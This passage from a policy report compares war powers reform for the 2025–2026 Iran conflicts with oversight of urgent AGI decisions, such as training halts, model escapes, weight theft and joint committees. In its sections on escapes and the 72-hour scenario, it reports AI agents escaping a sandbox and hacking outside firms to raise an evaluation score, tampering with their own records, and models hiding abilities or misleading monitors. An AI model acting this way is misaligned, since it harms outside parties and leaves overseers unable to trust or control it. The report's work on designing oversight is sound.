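Congress might well have approved the war if the vote had taken place in April, when both chambers narrowly refused to order a withdrawal. The war's opponents would then have been worse off than they actually were, because the 2014 bill offers no fast track for disapproval once Congress has approved a conflict. The bill would also have repealed the two parts of the War Powers Resolution that helped them most: the deadline that changed Collins's vote, and the procedure that let House Democrats force a vote on H.Con.Res. 86 over Johnson's objections.

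### The 2026 war under the 2021 bill

The 2021 bill would have required Congress to authorize the war before it began. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told a Brookings session for congressional staff in May that officials had declined to substantiate any imminent threat from Iran. Without an imminent threat, the self-defense exception would not have applied, and spending on the war would have been illegal from the first day. If the president's lawyers had claimed the exception anyway, he would still have had to stop fighting on March 20, 18 days before the ceasefire.

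Whether Congress would have authorized the war by then depends on the Senate's rules. Rand Paul was the only Republican senator voting to end the war until late April, so an authorization would probably have passed on a simple majority vote. But the bill has no fast track for authorizations, so Democrats had enough votes to block one with a filibuster and could have ended the war in March against the wishes of a majority.

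If a drafter had fixed that flaw and the authorization had passed, it could have lasted two years, until March 2028. Majorities in both chambers turned against the war in June, but they would have had to override a veto to end the authorization early. That month's votes fell 67 short of an override in the House and 16 short in the Senate. Requiring the president to win a majority vote therefore helps only if a majority opposes him when the deadline arrives.

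But Congress might have insisted on stricter terms. The Barrett and Murkowski proposals suggest that some Republicans would have voted for an authorization in exchange for a ban on ground troops or an end date in the summer. A drafter could write in an end date by limiting a first authorization to three or four months. The president would then have had to win another vote in June or July, about when he lost his majority.

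He could also have treated the July bombing as a new operation, with its own 20-day period. The blockade would have made this harder, because warships that stop another country's oil exports run a serious risk of hostilities every day, and that risk is enough for the bill to apply.

### Which failures a committee or a deadline would have fixed

A standing committee would have been most useful in June 2025. Half of its members would have been Democrats, so the president could not have told one party and left out the other. But neither the Commission's draft nor the 2014 bill would have covered the operation, because it was too short. A requirement to consult before any planned use of lethal force would have covered it, and the bombers' flight was long enough for the committee to meet.

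In Libya the leaders did get a meeting. The larger failure was that nobody had to take a position. The campaign lasted seven months, and the Senate held no floor vote on authorizing it during that time. A compulsory vote would have corrected that, provided the leaders introduced the resolution and their members agreed to take it up.

Neither remedy would have changed much in the summer of 2026. Members already knew about the war and had voted on it repeatedly, but a bare majority had no way to prevail. Only a rule that ends a war unless Congress continues to support it could have let that majority stop the war. The June vote makes the case for such a rule look clearer than it is, because the Senate majority depended on two absences and disappeared in July. But under that rule, the president would have had to assemble a majority despite any absences.

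None of the three texts would have reliably stopped the June 2025 strikes, which ended before a deadline or funding ban could take effect. The texts also wouldn't have settled by themselves whether the April ceasefire ended the 2026 war. The 2021 bill's definition gives Congress a stronger argument there, but somebody outside the executive branch still has to enforce it.

Presidents would also have adapted. Anderson argues that administrations practice "conspicuous compliance" with the 1973 law, stretching its terms but also adjusting the pace and size of operations so that the stretched reading looks plausible. This suggests that deadlines have some effect even when nobody enforces them. Under a 20-day limit, a president might therefore prefer short, violent campaigns, or pause on day 19. Under the 2014 bill, he might plan for six days. He might also ask Congress first, while his party still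 supported him, and in early 2026 he would probably have won the vote.

### Reforms proposed during the war

In a July 2026 Just Security article, Finucane and Tess Bridgeman, a National Security Council lawyer under Obama, recommend starting from the 2021 bill and its House companion. They would keep the automatic funding cutoff and the definitions but shorten the period for unauthorized defensive action from 20 days to less than a week. They note that Congress declared war on Japan the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor and passed the authorization against those responsible for September 11 within three days.

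Those examples show how fast Congress can act when almost everyone agrees, but they are little evidence of how fast a divided Congress would act. A limit that short would therefore need a guaranteed vote even more than the 20-day limit does.

Finucane and Bridgeman also favor a role for the courts, and note that the House companion bill has a mechanism to make judges more likely to hear war powers disputes. Anderson suggests that Congress could take some steps without a new law, by passing a concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The resolution could authorize Congress as an institution to sue, which might overcome the rule that individual members usually have no right to sue. It could also set up expedited procedures for a defense bill amendment cutting off money for the war. The lawsuit could still fail, and the president could still veto the defense bill, although he needs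 it.

Executive Functions' *A Different Way for Congress to Confront the President on War Powers* makes the more modest proposal that Congress vote on a statement of its own constitutional position. Some members who would not vote to end the attacks on Iran might support it. The president would certainly veto it. Like the June resolution, the statement would weaken the claim that Congress has acquiesced, but it would do nothing for troops already in the field.

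None of these proposals would revive the joint committee. They rely on deadlines, money and judges. Those tools suit a war that the president continued after both chambers had told him to stop. They suit June 2025 less well, because earlier consultation with both parties was about the only check that could have worked in time.

The speakers at the Brookings session doubted that Congress could pass a complete overhaul soon. Bridgeman suggested adding separate reforms to the annual defense bill, including a much shorter clock, a definition of hostilities and a right to sue. To attract votes from both parties, she would write them without mentioning Iran, or delay their effective date. If that date fell after the next presidential election, members would vote without knowing which party's president the law would bind.

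## Urgent AGI decisions and who makes them now

Decisions about AGI usually start with a company, whereas the three war powers proposals assume that the president makes the urgent decision and Congress tries to keep up. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring permission to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) or to use it inside the company that built it. Five urgent AGI decisions stand out.

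| Decision | Who decides today | Main federal powers | Duty to tell Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Let a much stronger model help build its successor** | The company | None written for this | None |
| **Halt a training run** | The company | Defense Production Act, on an untested reading | A yearly report |
| **Take control of a company's model or computers** | The president, if a statute allows it | Defense Production Act; emergency economic powers if a foreign interest is involved | Consultation, under the emergency powers only |
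| **Respond to an escaped or stolen model** | The company, then the FBI or the military | Computer crime law; military and covert powers abroad | Only for some operations abroad |
| **Use a new model in military or cyber operations** | The president and the Pentagon, if a company will supply it | Command of the armed forces | Within 48 hours for sensitive cyber operations; separate rules for covert action |

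### Building a successor and halting a training run

AI companies already use their models to write code and speed up research. The worry is full recursive self-improvement, in which models build better models without human involvement. A company moves toward this by giving a new model access to its research code and computers, which it can do the day training ends. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait for models that advance the frontier. Anthropic imposed this rule on itself and can drop it.

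The closest thing to a reporting duty is a 2025 California law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. No congressional committee has as clear a right to this information.

Companies also decide when to stop training. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September.

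A president who wanted to order a halt would probably turn to the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers Congress has to renew periodically. The Act lets him put defense contracts ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. His lawyers could argue that this includes allocating computing power away from a training run. That argument is a stretch, because Congress wrote the Act to get things produced, but it has a wartime precedent. In 1942 the War Production Board used a similar power to close most American gold mines and free their workers and equipment for other mines. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that the government did not owe the mine owners compensation.

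In 2023 President Biden also used the Defense Production Act to order companies to report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A later president could restore the requirement without asking Congress, but the reports would go to the executive branch.

### Taking control of a model or its computers

In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. He told Congress the next morning, and Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he needed authority from the Constitution or a statute and had neither. Congress's silence therefore left the president without power to seize private property, whereas in recent wars its silence has usually left presidents free to continue fighting.

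The Defense Production Act might let a president demand priority use of a company's model or data centers, but it doesn't clearly let him take over the company. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets him block transactions in property in which a foreigner has an interest, once he has declared an emergency over a foreign threat. The act would help against a foreign buyer of stolen software but hardly at all against an American laboratory. It also tells the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance", a phrase that has achieved little in the War Powers Resolution.

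The government can also apply softer pressure as a customer. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The main procurement law on such risks requires the Pentagon to notify congressional committees of its determination. This may entitle Congress to learn that the Pentagon is dropping a supplier, but not that the supplier has trained a dangerous model.

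### Responding to an escape or a theft

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its training.

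If a model kept running on someone else's machines, the FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to remove it. The FBI got such a warrant in 2021 to remove malicious code from hacked Microsoft email servers. That process doesn't require anyone to tell Congress. Federal agencies must report a major breach of their own systems to Congress within seven days, but that rule doesn't cover AI companies.

Theft raises a similar problem. Anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model. Anthropic is now publicly traded, so if it judged such a theft material to its business, securities rules would normally give it four business days to tell investors. Shareholders could learn of the theft before the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee does.

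The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A foreign government could therefore hear of an incident before Congress does. Alton Frye noticed the same oddity in plans for nuclear escalation.

### Military and cyber operations

The executive branch does owe Congress some notice here. The Pentagon must tell the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military cyber operation. Covert action requires a presidential finding and a report to the intelligence committees, or to the Gang of Eight in the most sensitive cases.

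These duties depend on what the operation does and whether the government will admit to it, not on which AI system carries it out. If the Pentagon let a new model find its own way into a foreign network, the committees would learn of the operation, but the 48-hour rule doesn't expressly require the notice to mention the model. Lawmakers could therefore approve of every target without knowing that an AI had started choosing them.

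### What the companies asked for in 2026

In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for a slowdown yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes it as expecting that pacing would be needed "at some point in the future".

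Within weeks, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, decided that the time had come for companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that progress had been so fast since roughly the summer that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

His November essay outlines a law with five elements. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

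- a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and discloses serious incidents;
- government agencies, or organizations they license, test the models, and the government can block a release, an internal deployment or a training run that poses an unacceptable risk;
- outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee;
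- a much stronger model has to wait before it can help improve future ones;
- the law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the legal wait at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. For the last element, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds run by a qualified agency to a cap on computing power. A model that crossed a threshold without matching safeguards could not go ahead. Parekh compares this to a license to train, which seems right, since the agency could act without showing imminent harm.

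That would be a much broader power than the one in a draft bill that Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers in October. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the draft would have limited government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither version, as reported, gives members of Congress a role in individual decisions. Congress would write the law, and officials would apply it through what Amodei calls "a well-defined administrative process".

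*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published six days before the November essay, helps explain the urgency. It drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and some want training to stop, so they may emphasize the worst tests. But Anthropic itself replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good reason not to tie a legal duty to public release.

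### Critics of the November plan

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). The charge is that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a generally chilly reception outside Anthropic.

The charge has some force, because a rich company can afford testing and resident evaluators more easily than a new one. But companies that want to capture a regulator usually ask for protection from state laws and lawsuits, and Amodei does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the law should not shield a company from liability. The October draft is better evidence for Sacks's charge, since it would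 have restricted what the government could do.

Mowshowitz criticizes the plan from the opposite side. He supports much of it but doubts Amodei's premise that careful work can make the risks very small, and he considers even Anthropic's practices inadequate.

OpenAI published an essay hours after Amodei's. It called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh found that it included no government role or means of enforcement. Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had warned in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody had settled what "pacing" means in practice, and that policymakers would turn to a flawed version unless someone worked out a better one first.

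### Bills that would give the government power to act

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), but few of them deal with emergencies.

The AI Kill Switch Act comes closest. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Lieu's office. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The bill would give the executive branch a clear legal power to deal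 with an escaped model while its developer still controls the computers, but the developer's switch would not work on a stolen copy.

Senate negotiators were working on a broader draft in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws. That might include laws like California's, which provides for reports on internal use.

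In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI systems before companies could deploy them. The department would also develop options for Congress, including nationalization, in case superintelligence seemed likely. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a bipartisan AI safety bill on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

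Democrats take over both chambers in January 2027. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Newsweek that the administration would veto anything they passed, and that a bipartisan approach was possible but unlikely. A bill to restrain AI companies may therefore need two-thirds majorities to override a veto, as a resolution to end a war does.

### Proposals for a congressional AI committee

Lawmakers can't oversee AI decisions they don't hear about. In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had to request a classified briefing for senators on how the administration was testing powerful models, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). Two days later a coalition of advocacy groups told senators that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents involving unreleased models. The groups wrote that neither the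 public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do", in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

Several senators want a new committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for majority leader, asking them to consider such a committee and a ban on recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, answered with a plan for a bipartisan committee of both chambers and a larger role for existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, from the Center for American Progress, proposes a joint body to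 address the dangers of automated AI research in particular.

Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, offers as a model the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress set up in the 1940s to oversee nuclear energy and abolished in 1977. It had nine members from each chamber and could send its own bills to the floor. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of nuclear weapons and power, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Slotkin wants an AI committee "with full power to pass laws", which no committee can have after *Chadha*. She presumably means the power to write bills that both chambers would then vote on.

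In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) would start with a bipartisan commission of public and private members, like those that followed the Cold War and the September 11 attacks. She would take some steps immediately, such as requiring independent reviewers inside AI companies. Any of these bodies would need experts. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) wants Congress to rebuild the in-house technology research office it closed in 1995.

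Most of this work concerns private companies. Oversight would look different if the government built AGI itself. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI and give the executive branch broad contracting authority. The recommendation did not include a body to oversee the work. The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for oversight. Officials briefed three House leaders in February 1944 and a few senators that June, mainly to secure continued funding, when the work was already far advanced.

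### How these decisions differ from war

Troops and ships are hard to hide for long, but a company can finish training a model and start using it internally without any outward sign. Covert action and cyber operations can also be hidden, as the June 2025 strikes on Iran were until the bombs fell. Unlike a bombing, though, the internal use of a model might never become public.

Congress funds almost every American war and can refuse the money, but it can't stop an OpenAI training run that way because it doesn't pay for it. The closest military parallel is the Iran-Contra affair, which relied on money Congress hadn't appropriated. The president already commands the armed forces when a war starts, but he may have no power over a privately owned laboratory until Congress gives him some.

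Few people outside the AI companies understand the facts. This is partly true of war as well. In 2002, most members of Congress could not check the intelligence on Iraq, but Senator Feingold could at least question CIA officials who doubted the president's case. The people who can test an unreleased model generally work for the company that wants to use it, unless the company has let in outside evaluators. Even these testers may be wrong, because according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give monitors a false account.

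Some effects become permanent within hours. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a thief has copied them, and a model's escape may leave no time to tell anyone first. The other AI decisions allow more time than the word "urgent" suggests. Anthropic moved the start of a training run from November to January, Amodei's legal wait would last two or three months, and a decision to let a model work on its successor leaves time to tell many people. Jeremy Stone found the same about the first use of nuclear weapons.

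In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares Congress to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. That slowness matters more when a rival won't wait. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is substantial. Generals make the same complaint about waiting for a vote while the enemy prepares. A president can't pass a law that binds the enemy, but Congress can make every American company wait the same 60 days. Because it can't make a Chinese company wait, Amodei pairs his speed limit with tighter controls on chip exports and better protection for model weights.

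## Which features would work for AGI decisions

A standing committee with its own technical staff would be useful for AGI decisions, and so would powers that expire unless Congress renews them. The timing rules in the war powers texts would mostly fail, because they let a president act before explaining why. None of the three texts mentions AI, so applying their features to AI is an inference, except where this report names a proposal that already does so.

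### A committee that meets before the emergency

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI progress could outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare their responses in advance. Their colleagues on the paper include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton. Their argument is the best reason to set up a joint committee early. A president with three days to decide needs to know already which members of Congress to consult, and those members need to understand basics such as what a training run is.

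The joint committee would also need something to discuss at its regular meetings. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments and outside auditors on how much of their research AI does, how fast their methods are improving, how they decide to use a model more widely inside the company, and what has gone wrong. If the committee received these reports every quarter, its members would already roughly understand the situation when a president called.

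Staff would matter more for AGI decisions than for war. At the 2009 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing, Kerry asked whether the joint committee could do without staff. It perhaps could for war, since members have aides who follow the armed forces full time. But few congressional aides could judge whether a test would have caught a model that was hiding an ability. The 2014 bill makes staff optional, but a version for AGI should require a technical staff, send them the test results directly and let them question the people who ran the tests.

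Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, propose that governments notify legislators within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous cyber weapon. They argue that the questioning matters because officials can easily produce a reassuring written notice, but would struggle to keep a false story consistent when asked repeatedly who reviewed the system and what the reviewers considered. They know of no direct test of this idea in classified oversight, though cross-examination works this way elsewhere.

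Hiring the right people would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns against treating general expertise in machine learning as expertise in catastrophic risk. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in that field. She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent evaluators such as METR. Congress would compete for those people with companies that can pay far more.

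The law should also state that the committee may examine decisions that officials have not yet made or carried out. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that several of the laws granting access to secrets exclude current operations. Australia's committee may not review particular operations that "have been, are being or are proposed to be undertaken". They conclude that at most one of the six, the US intelligence committees, could lawfully receive the notice they propose, and only for some operations. A law that promised only "access to relevant information" might create a committee that learned a lot about AI but could not examine a decision still being made.

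The joint committee could only advise, because it cannot hold a veto under *Chadha*, but Congress could give a veto to another body. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts for a government AGI project. An act of Congress would give the board power to approve or refuse training at a new scale and the internal use of a new model. Her proposal is based partly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Such a board would be part of the executive branch, so it could hold a veto under *Chadha*. However, a president who could dismiss the members could get the answer he wanted. The joint committee would be well placed to notice that and tell the rest of Congress.

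### Triggers tied to events

The seven-day test in the Commission's draft and the 2014 bill would not work for AGI decisions, because it would cover a routine training run, which can last three months, but not the copying of a model's weights, which can take hours. The 2021 bill's trigger would not work either, because training a model involves no lethal force.

Hastings-Woodhouse offers a better starting point. In her design, technical teams report to the project's leaders on a regular schedule, whenever they increase computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability from a set list. Companies had already adopted rules of this kind. By her account, OpenAI reran its tests each time effective computing power doubled, Anthropic each time it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold.

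No statute contains the following list. It extends her idea from a project's leaders to a congressional committee, and the deadlines are only illustrative.

| Event | What staff could check | Notice to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| **A planned training run above a set size** | Reservations of computers | 30 days before it starts |
| **Access for a new model to its successor's code or training** | The signed approval and the access logs | Before access begins |
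| **A transfer of weights to another agency, company or country** | The transfer order | Before the transfer |
| **A dangerous ability found in testing** | The test results | Within a day |
| **A theft or an escape** | Security logs | Within hours of discovery |

A president can't avoid these triggers by predicting a short operation, but he could try to avoid them in other ways. Malik and colleagues admit that in their first version, the duty to notify depended on an internal finding about who was responsible for the weapon, so officials could escape it by never making the finding. They propose tying the duty to the authorization itself instead. An AGI law could do the same by forbidding access until a named official signs for it, so that every lawful decision leaves a record.

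Size thresholds are easier to get around. A project could split one large training run into several smaller ones, or keep improving an existing model instead of training a new one. The staff would need to revise the thresholds often, which is another reason to make the staff permanent.

Some researchers doubt that anyone can define the right events. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a survey by Field, Douglas and Krueger of 25 AI researchers. Fourteen ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but respondents were skeptical of fixed red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk.

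That objection is strong against a law that bans whatever crosses the line, but weaker against a duty to hold a meeting, because an unnecessary meeting does little harm. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore recommends setting the threshold for reporting well below the one for stopping work. A harder problem is that outsiders can't see most of these events, so for private companies the triggers would depend on something like the resident evaluators in Amodei's plan.

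### Waiting before the act, or counting after it

Under the 2014 bill's three-day exception for secrecy, a president could send a model's weights to an ally and consult the committee only after the transfer could no longer be undone. The compulsory vote would come even later. Feingold thought that a vote after 30 days would have come too late for Iraq, and a troop deployment is easier to reverse than a transfer of weights.

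AI could also advance much further in 30 days than it does now. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI took over all AI research and no other bottleneck emerged, progress might be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A vote after 30 days would then follow the equivalent of ten months of progress at today's pace. The estimate rests on limited data, but a drafter should not assume that a month will always be a short time.

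With a waiting period, the delay comes before the action. The Supreme Court has accepted laws that require officials to report a plan to Congress and wait before carrying it out, and *Chadha* itself distinguished these laws from the legislative veto. During the wait, Congress can pass a law or do nothing, so no committee needs a power it can't lawfully hold. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would work this way, though as reported it gives Congress no role. If the joint committee received notice on the first day, somebody outside the company and the executive branch could use the time to consider the plan.

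A waiting period gives Congress time to act but doesn't help it get the votes. Presidents already have to notify Congress of large arms sales and normally wait 15 or 30 days, and Congress has never blocked a sale. A deadline that runs from the start of an operation, like the 20 days in the 2021 bill, has more force, provided that the activity is still going on and someone can stop it. A training run or the seizure of a data center meets that condition, but a transfer of weights doesn't. A bill covering AGI decisions therefore needs a waiting period before irreversible steps and a deadline for continuing activities.

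Stopping something dangerous should not have to wait, so consultation after the fact is acceptable in that case, even though it works badly for starting a war. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run at once, and require more senior approval the longer the pause lasted. She suggests a simple majority of the board for reversible decisions and a larger one for decisions that may be permanent. By the same reasoning, a president should be able to halt his own project immediately and tell the committee within a day, but should have to tell it in advance before letting a model build its successor.

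Consultation still needs some exception for secrecy. Malik and colleagues point to Canada, where a minister can keep a committee of legislators from reviewing an ongoing activity if the review would do harm. The minister has to give reasons, and the restriction ends when the activity does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee when officials authorize the activity, so the government could postpone the review but not the notice. This works for a cyber operation, but a postponed review of an irreversible step would be as useless as a late vote.

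### What an automatic funding cutoff could reach

The spending ban in Section 108 of the 2021 bill could stop much of a government AGI project if Congress rewrote it for that purpose. It could cover salaries, payments to contractors, and time on government computers such as those at the national laboratories. In one respect it would be easier to audit than a ban on war spending, because a large training run occupies particular machines for weeks, and their operators keep records of who uses them.

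The ban would not apply to a company that trained a model with its own money. The government could cancel its contracts with the company, which would hurt the company but would not stop the training run. Officials might exploit this by asking a contractor to continue at its own expense and promising to make up the cost later. The ban should therefore also cover the use of government staff, data and computers, whoever pays for the rest.

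Suddenly cutting off all spending could be dangerous, because the project would have no money to guard the weights or monitor the model. Congress faced a similar problem with troops in the field, and a similar solution applies here, which is to allow spending only to secure, monitor and shut down the system.

Christopher mentioned a milder tool at the 2009 Senate hearing. He said that if both chambers disapproved of a war and the president vetoed their resolution, each chamber could adopt a rule letting members object to any further military appropriation. Congress could adopt a similar rule for an AGI project that skipped a required notice. The rule would not need the president's signature, but a majority could waive it, and it would affect only new funding.

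### Powers that expire

When a company funds itself, the nearest equivalent to a funding cutoff is a legal power that expires. A president needs authority from Congress to take over a company's computers, so Congress can decide how long that authority lasts.

The U.S. Senate's 2021 bill does this with its 30-day limit on national emergencies. The president would have to name the laws he wanted to use. If Congress let his powers under those laws lapse, contracts made under them would end, and unspent money transferred for the emergency would return to its original purpose. He could not declare another emergency over the same circumstances for the rest of his term. The bill also provides a fast track for approval, which its war powers title lacks, and lets senators strike individual powers from the list. For example, Congress could let a president block a foreign buyer but not commandeer a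 data center.

These rules would not cover the Defense Production Act, which a president can use without declaring an emergency. An AGI law would need its own expiry date for that authority.

A drafter also has to consider what happens when a permission or order expires. If a permission to train expires, the training stops. But a dangerous run can resume if an order to halt it expires while Congress is deadlocked. The permission should clearly expire. Whether the halt order should expire is a harder question, because a government with an indefinite power to stop training could abuse it. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows research at every company except a favored one. A halt of perhaps 60 days, with a guaranteed vote before it ended, would limit that abuse at some risk to safety. The risk would be tolerable if ordinary safety rules still applied afterward, but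 Congress has not yet passed any.

Expiry can't undo what a model has already produced, so the law should specify what happens to weights trained under a lapsed permission. For instance, it could require the project to store them offline until Congress decides.

### A decision due in 72 hours

Suppose the government runs an AGI project. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its director tells the president that a new model has finished testing and asks for permission to let it design and train its successor. Intelligence agencies believe a foreign rival is a few weeks from the same step. The director wants to start in 72 hours.

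Neither bill would apply to this decision, so the table uses their methods rather than their definitions. The combination assumes that Congress has passed a law on government AGI projects. Under that law, a new model may not work on its successor until the joint committee has had the full file for 72 hours and both a safety board and the president have approved. Any permitted work starts in an isolated system. Permission lasts 30 days, with a guaranteed vote on renewal.

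| Hour | 2014 bill's method | 2021 bill's method | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | President calls the committee, or decides that secrecy rules it out | President reports to Congress and asks for a law | Committee and staff receive the request and test results |
| **12** | Members hear the president's case | Senate leaders seek an immediate vote, and one senator objects | Members question the director and the testers |
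| **36** | Members may object | Leaders start the process of ending debate | Staff report their doubts, and analysts defend their estimate of the rival |
| **60** | President decides | Debate continues | Board votes, and the president decides in writing |
| **72** | Model starts work | No law, so the model may not start | Model starts in isolation, or the request has failed |
| **120** | | If the president claimed self-defense and started anyway, first notice due | |
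| **159** | Late consultation due, if he cited secrecy | | |
| **240** | | Full report and request for a law due | |
| **552** | | Work must stop without a law | |
| **792** | Leaders must introduce a resolution of approval | | Permission expires unless Congress has renewed it |

The 2014 bill's method works reasonably well if the president acts in good faith. Twenty members hear the plan while he can still drop it. But their staff may have seen only what he chose to show the committee. If he cites secrecy, he can wait until the end of Sunday to consult the members, when the model has been running for more than three and a half days. Any vote in Congress comes weeks later, and he can veto a resolution of disapproval.

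**The 2021 bill's method** prevents an unauthorized start, at least on paper. But it has no fast track, so a handful of senators could delay approval past the three days even if 90 others were in favor. The president's report would also have to be mostly unclassified, so the rival would learn what was coming.

A president in that position would be tempted to call the rival's progress an immediate threat and claim the self-defense exception. The claim would be weak, since training a model is not an attack. But if nobody stopped him, the new model could work on its successor for 20 days before the deadline. If Congress passed a law in time, the law could last two years, long enough to cover several generations of models.

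**The combination** gets the right information to the right people before the start. It depends on fast communication. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a government precedent called CRITIC, a warning system set up in 1959 that in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system could send urgent information to the committee's staff.

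It could still fail in several ways. Thirty-six hours is enough to read test results but probably not to repeat the tests, and a model that recognizes a test may hide what it can do. The analysts could be wrong about the rival, and the president could replace board members who resisted. Isolation might also fail. Chan and colleagues recount that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents in the July 2026 escape were supposed to be isolated from each other, but coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with their own records. When the permission came up for renewal, members would be voting on a project already under way, and such votes have usually favored the president.

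The committee probably could not extend the wait by its own vote, for the same reason it can't hold a veto. Its members could introduce a resolution, but Congress would be unlikely to pass it by Thursday.

The best protection in this example comes before hour 0. The new model took months to train, and the project surely knew during that time what it might do next. If the project had given notice when it planned the training run, the committee could have spent those months on the question of a successor. The 72-hour deadline would then apply only to the final test results and the news about the rival.

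### Would the delay lose a race?

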